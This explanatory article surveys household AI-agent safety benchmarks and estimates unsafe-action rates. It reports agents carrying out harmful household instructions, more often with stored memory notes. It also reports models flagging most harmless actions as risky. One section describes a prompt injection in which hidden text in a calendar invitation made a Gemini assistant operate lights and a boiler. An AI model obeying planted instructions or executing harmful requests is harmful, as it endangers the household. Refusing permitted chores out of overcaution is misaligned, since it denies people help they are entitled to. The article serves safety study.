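The researchers also tried passing the second copy's findings to the one doing the chore. Qwen 3 VL 32B then dealt with 71% of the microwave hazards, up from under 1%, and its average rose from 20% to 33%. But the share of burners it turned off fell from 71% to 44%. The second copy also raises many false alarms. In scenes where the researchers had added no hazard, nearly every model reported a hazard more than half the time, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in 87% of cases even with a text description. Some of these alarms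 may have been about real, minor risks, but a robot that stopped for all of them would get little done.

### Precautions in the wrong order

*IS-Bench* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) checks the order of a robot's actions in 161 simulated scenarios with 388 safety risks, because a check of the final scene can miss unsafe steps. For example, if a robot puts an apple on a dirty plate and then wipes the plate, the final scene looks safe. For about a quarter of the risks, the robot has to act before a dangerous step, such as by moving a bottle of oil off the stove before turning on the heat. For the rest, it has to act afterwards, such as by turning the stove off.

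Some hazards only appear after the robot has started a task. For example, it may not see that a plate is stained until it opens the cupboard, so it can't plan for the stains at the beginning. At each step, the model gets new pictures from five cameras around the room and chooses one of 18 skills. These cameras show more of the home than would be visible to a real robot, which sees only what is in front of it.

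The researchers tested GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and open models from the Qwen, InternVL and Llama families. Every model received a general reminder to consider safety.

| Model | Tasks completed | Completed safely | Precautions taken before a risky step | Precautions taken after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.8% | 42.5% | 30.3% | 90.5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76.3% | 38.8% | 23.5% | 82.4% |
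| GPT-4o | 81.3% | 33.8% | 16.7% | 81.5% |

Precautions after a step are probably easier because the model can work them out from its own list of actions. If the list includes turning on the stove, a later step should turn it off. Precautions before a step depend on looking at the room. Before heating an oven, for example, the model should check that there is no plastic tray inside and no toddler standing next to it.

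Asking the models to list the risks before planning helped Gemini 2.5 Pro more than GPT-4o. Gemini more than doubled the share of precautions it took beforehand, to 63%, and safely completed 52.5% of tasks. GPT-4o also took more precautions, but its task completion fell from 81% to 54%, and the share it completed safely did not change.

When the researchers gave the models the exact safety conditions for each task, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro met more than 90% of them. Lu and colleagues conclude that the main weakness is noticing risks rather than acting on them. This is compatible with *SafetyALFRED*, where models did not act on hazards they could recognise, because they recognised those hazards only when asked. In both experiments, the models had the relevant knowledge but often failed to use it during a chore. Listing the exact conditions removes the difficult part of the task, and nobody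 can write such a list for every room in advance.

### Warnings that come too early

If an agent overlooks hazards while working, a separate model could watch it and raise the alarm. *HomeSafe-Bench* (Pu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 438 short videos of robots doing something dangerous at home. Some videos came from a physical simulation and others from a video generator, and people removed the clips that broke the laws of physics. The team drew some of the dangers from the same American hospital records that have no code for a robot vacuum.

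For each video, annotators marked when the robot first moved towards danger, when harm became very likely, and when the harm occurred. The best time to warn is between the first moment and 200 milliseconds before the second. GPT-5.1 warned within that period in only 14% of videos, warned too early in 38%, and missed the danger in 29%. Claude Opus 4.1 missed the danger in just 10% but warned too early in 67%. InternVL3.5-8B, a small open model, had the best overall score, but it warned at the best time in only 22% of videos.

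Every video contains a hazard, so the share of hazards detected means little by itself. A program that sounded an alarm at the first frame would detect all of them. The early warnings indicate false alarms better, but some may have been reasonable. Annotators disagreed by about a second on average over when the robot had first moved towards danger, and the team had to relabel 238 videos.

Speed is a further problem. Pu and colleagues built a system in which a small, fast model monitors continuously and passes doubtful cases to a larger one. The system took 3.1 seconds to respond on average, half as long as a large model working alone. A robot moving at half a metre a second travels about 1.5 metres in that time. A 3.1-second response could be fast enough to stop a robot from heating a sealed container, because pressure takes time to build up. It is much too slow to stop an arm that is about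 to hit somebody, which would require a simpler sensor acting directly on the motors.

### Dangerous instructions

Agents also need to refuse some requests. SafeAgentBench, which Yin, Pang and colleagues introduced in 2024, has 750 household tasks, many of them deliberately hazardous. The best early agents refused only 5 to 10% of the hazardous instructions.

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, ran harmful instructions from the same benchmark on GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek-V3.2 and four sizes of Qwen3. The models carried out between 16% and 30% of them. Subtracting these rates from 100% does not give a figure comparable to the 2024 one, because a model can fail to carry out an instruction without refusing it. The smallest model, Qwen3-8B, had the lowest rate, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest. On a test of harmful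 tasks in a web browser, the order was reversed for these two models, with Claude carrying out 17% and Qwen3-8B 65%. Qwen3-8B's low rate on the household tasks may well have been due to its limited ability to follow the instructions.

The experiment mainly tested the effect of memory. The agents stored notes on how they had done harmless chores and looked up the most relevant ones before each new task. With these notes, all seven models carried out more of the harmful instructions. The rate rose from 30% to 39% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 24.5% to 36% for DeepSeek-V3.2. Longer instructions without the notes had little effect, so the content of the notes caused the increase. The notes seem to have made the agents more inclined to act because they described getting things done.

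This matters for assistants that learn a family's routines. For example, a note on how to light the gas fire becomes dangerous if a child asks for it. Zhao and colleagues found that adding notes about past refusals reduced the problem but made the agents refuse some harmless requests. Part of the increase in unsafe behaviour came from greater competence. In 39% of the cases where Claude had become unsafe, the notes had mainly helped it write its plan in the right format, so the earlier "safe" result had come from a formatting error.

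An ordinary instruction can also be dangerous because of what is in the room. *SafeMind* (2025) describes a benchmark of 5,558 examples, each with an instruction and a computer-generated picture. In one, the instruction is to turn on the microwave, and the picture shows a cat inside it. The seven models tested were GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek-VL2 and two sizes of Qwen2.5. They produced safe plans for only 10 to 29% of the hazardous scenes of this type. When the instruction itself stated the safety rule, GPT-4o and Claude followed it about 90% of the time.

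Extra checks helped considerably. An agent built on GPT-4o that looked up safety rules and checked its plan at each stage acted safely in 73% of the hazardous scenes. In 60%, it both avoided the harm and did what the user had asked, for instance by getting the cat out first. Refusing would also have protected the cat, but a family would soon stop using an assistant that refused whenever it was in doubt.

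### Children, pets and bystanders

Few of these tests involve anyone who might get hurt, and none described here focuses on a child or an animal moving around while the robot works.

| Test | People and animals |
|---|---|
| SafetyALFRED | None among the six hazards |
| IS-Bench | Only the robot changes anything in the home |
| HomeSafe-Bench | Injuries to people, but no category for children or pets |
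| SafeMindBench | People and pets in still pictures |
| HomeSafeBench | Dangerous objects within a child's reach |

*HomeSafeBench* (Yao, Wen and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a model can move through a simulated home and report hazards, such as a kitchen knife on a TV stand. It is separate from a video test with nearly the same name. The best model scored 34.7% on a measure that combines how many hazards it found with how many of its reports were correct. A person who did 50 of the 1,000 inspections scored 98%. The models were particularly poor at finding objects that might fall and objects that endanger children.

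Here the models mostly reported too few hazards, whereas in *SafetyALFRED* they reported hazards that were not there. This is probably because the tasks differ. Models tend to report danger when they are given one picture and asked directly whether it shows any, but they tend to miss hazards such as a knife when they have to decide for themselves where to look.

A knife on a TV stand also stays where it is, while a crawling infant can be in the hall when the robot plans its route and under its feet ten seconds later. The household benchmarks leave out this kind of movement, much as the European mower standard left out a kneeling child until 2020, so a good score on them is little evidence of how safe the robot would be around the infant. *SafeMind* also includes privacy violations, such as looking into a bathroom or recording a sensitive conversation, but its main scores combine these with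 physical dangers.

People are difficult to simulate because they react to the robot. A toddler may run from it or try to hug it, and a simulation that includes only one of these behaviours doesn't test the other. Even so, a dummy child that crawls along a few random paths would be better than an empty kitchen. The mower tests showed that even a wooden stick can be a useful stand-in.

### Models in charge of a body

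In the simulations above, picking up a phone is a single command that always works. In 2025, the firm Andon Labs tested language models in conditions closer to a real home with Butter-Bench. The models controlled a camera-equipped robot, similar to a robot vacuum, that had to help deliver butter to somebody in an office. Its tasks included finding the right package, noticing that the person had moved, and waiting until they had taken the butter. The models included Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5. The best scored 40%, while people controlling the same robot averaged 95%.

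The people used the same wheels and camera, so hardware doesn't explain most of the difference. The models had the most trouble planning multi-step routes and understanding what people needed. A slow robot with no arms can't do much harm by leaving before someone has taken the butter, but a humanoid that lets go of a hot pan before someone has a grip on it could cause a serious burn.

Newer models can control more complicated machines. For *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (November 2026), the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis had language models control a simulated humanoid in ten tasks. It reports that the best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 test episodes. This is impressive for a general-purpose model, but it would not be acceptable from a machine that empties the dishwasher every day. The success rate also doesn't measure safety, because the robot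 could have stood still or fallen over in the 39 failed episodes. For anyone standing nearby, that difference matters more than the total.

The difference between this score and the one from Butter-Bench does not measure progress between 2025 and 2026, because the tasks and robots were different. A simulated robot also never has to deal with worn joints, a greasy camera or interference from a pet.

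### A calendar invitation that worked the lights

In all of these tests, the instructions come from the household. In 2025, the security researchers Ben Nassi, Stav Cohen and Or Yair showed that they can also come from a stranger. They hid instructions in a calendar invitation and sent it to the user of a Gemini assistant. When the user asked about their schedule, Gemini read the invitation, and the hidden instructions could then make it operate home appliances, such as lights and a boiler.

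This was a prompt injection, a failure of the interpreting link. A language model receives its owner's request and the text it has looked up as one stream of words, with nothing that reliably separates instructions from information. The attacker only needs to get the assistant to read some text, such as an invitation, which almost anyone can send without a stolen password. The permission check that DJI's servers lacked would not stop this attack, because the assistant is authorized to operate the boiler.

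Google responded by adding several defences, including confirmation requests before sensitive actions and software that looks for suspicious instructions. Confirmation should work better here than it does against the assistant's own mistakes, because someone who asked about tomorrow's meetings has good reason to say no when asked whether to turn on the boiler.

Detection software will miss some attacks because attackers can keep rewording them. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier test in which agents using GPT-4 were vulnerable to planted instructions 24 to 47% of the time. Current assistants probably do much better, but an attacker who can send a million invitations needs only a tiny success rate. A safer design would prevent the assistant from operating appliances while it is handling text from strangers,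 though this would also rule out some useful requests, such as reading an invitation and warming the house before the guests arrive.

### Seven unsafe actions a year

Suppose a household AI agent carries out 20 actions a day and one in a thousand is unsafe. In a year, it will carry out 20 × 365 = 7,300 actions, of which about seven will be unsafe.

The benchmarks suggest that a risk of one in a thousand per action could be too low for an agent that does chores, though it may seem high for one that mostly dims lights. The risk per action is the chance of meeting a hazard multiplied by the chance of mishandling it. If one action in 400 involves a hazard like those in *SafetyALFRED*, the agent will meet about 18 a year. Gemini 2.5 Pro mishandled 40% of the hazards when it had a text description and 67% when it had only pictures. At those rates, the agent would mishandle about seven hazards a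 year with text and twelve with pictures alone. The one-in-400 figure is the weak part of this estimate, because nobody has counted how often hazards such as a phone left in a sink occur in homes.

The calculation also treats every home as average. If errors are independent, a home has a 45% chance of at least one unsafe action in any 30 days. But software errors tend to repeat. An agent that has learned to turn on a heater under a clothes rack may do so every morning. The same average could then mean 365 unsafe actions a year in one home out of 50 and none in the other 49. The family in that home would be in far more danger than average, though they would also be more likely to notice the problem.

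Not every unsafe action causes damage. If one in a hundred does, a home would have an accident about every 14 years, and a million homes would have around 73,000 accidents a year. This estimate also leaves out the effect of people, who may prevent some accidents by moving the phone themselves and cause others by relying on an agent that has been right 999 times.

Testing for an error rate this low takes far more trials than any of these benchmarks contains. By the rule of thumb used above for humanoids, an agent would have to carry out 3,000 typical actions with no unsafe ones to show with 95% confidence that its rate of unsafe actions is below one in a thousand. In one home, that would take five months. Handling all 388 risks in *IS-Bench* correctly would show, with the same confidence, only that the agent mishandles fewer than 0.8% of such risks.

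### Does general knowledge help?

The most hopeful argument for household AI agents is that they should cope much better with unusual environments because they understand things no designer planned for, such as the dark rugs that robot vacuums mistake for stairs.

When given a text description of the scene and asked about hazards, Gemini 2.5 Pro recognised 92.5% of the kitchen hazards, including metal in a microwave, without needing a programmed rule for each one. A conventional machine would have recognised none of them.

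The evidence on using this knowledge is much less favourable. *EMBGUARD* (Choi, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) paired each of 329 photographs of real homes and laboratories with an action. Watering a plant, for example, is normally harmless, but not if there is a power strip underneath. Moving the power strip away first is harmless in the same room. On a sample with equal numbers of risky and harmless cases, people judged 85.6% correctly and GPT-5.1 judged 55.5% correctly, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

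The models' main error was excessive caution. Gemini 2.5 Pro labelled 83% of the harmless cases as risky. At that rate, an agent that checked 20 harmless actions a day would raise about 17 false alarms, and its owner would soon switch the checks off. The model could identify the danger of combining water and electricity, but not whether a given action would bring them together. Such general knowledge can help an agent identify possible dangers in a kitchen, but is not enough for it to decide reliably whether to carry on.

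The safety tests mostly used models from 2024 and 2025. The best models of late 2026 are far more capable and would very likely score higher. In *SafetyALFRED*, the strongest models also handled hazards best. But more capable models are not always safer. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 were worse than a small open model at timing their warnings, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 carried out more harmful household instructions than GPT-4o, which is more than a year older.

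Li and colleagues ran twelve models on four safety benchmarks for AI agents and found no sign that the rankings agreed. Agreement was 0.10 on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect). If general ability were enough to make a model safe, the same models should have ranked safest on every benchmark. With only four benchmarks, none involving household robots, this doesn't prove that the rankings conflict, but a maker could still choose the test on which its model looks best.

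The comparison with older devices is also complicated. A robot vacuum's drop sensor is crude, but it makes the robot back away every time, and a vacuum can't make mistakes such as putting metal in a microwave. Language models can handle more situations than older machines, but they will also encounter more hazards. No published experiment has compared the number of accidents a conventional device and a language-model agent have in the same set of awkward rooms.

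Training a model specifically on hazards may help more than general knowledge. Yao and colleagues trained a small model on example inspections of simulated homes, with different rooms and dangerous objects from those in their test homes. Its score on their home inspections rose from 18.7% to 45.3%, well above that of the best general-purpose model they tested. It still found far fewer hazards than a person walking through the same rooms.
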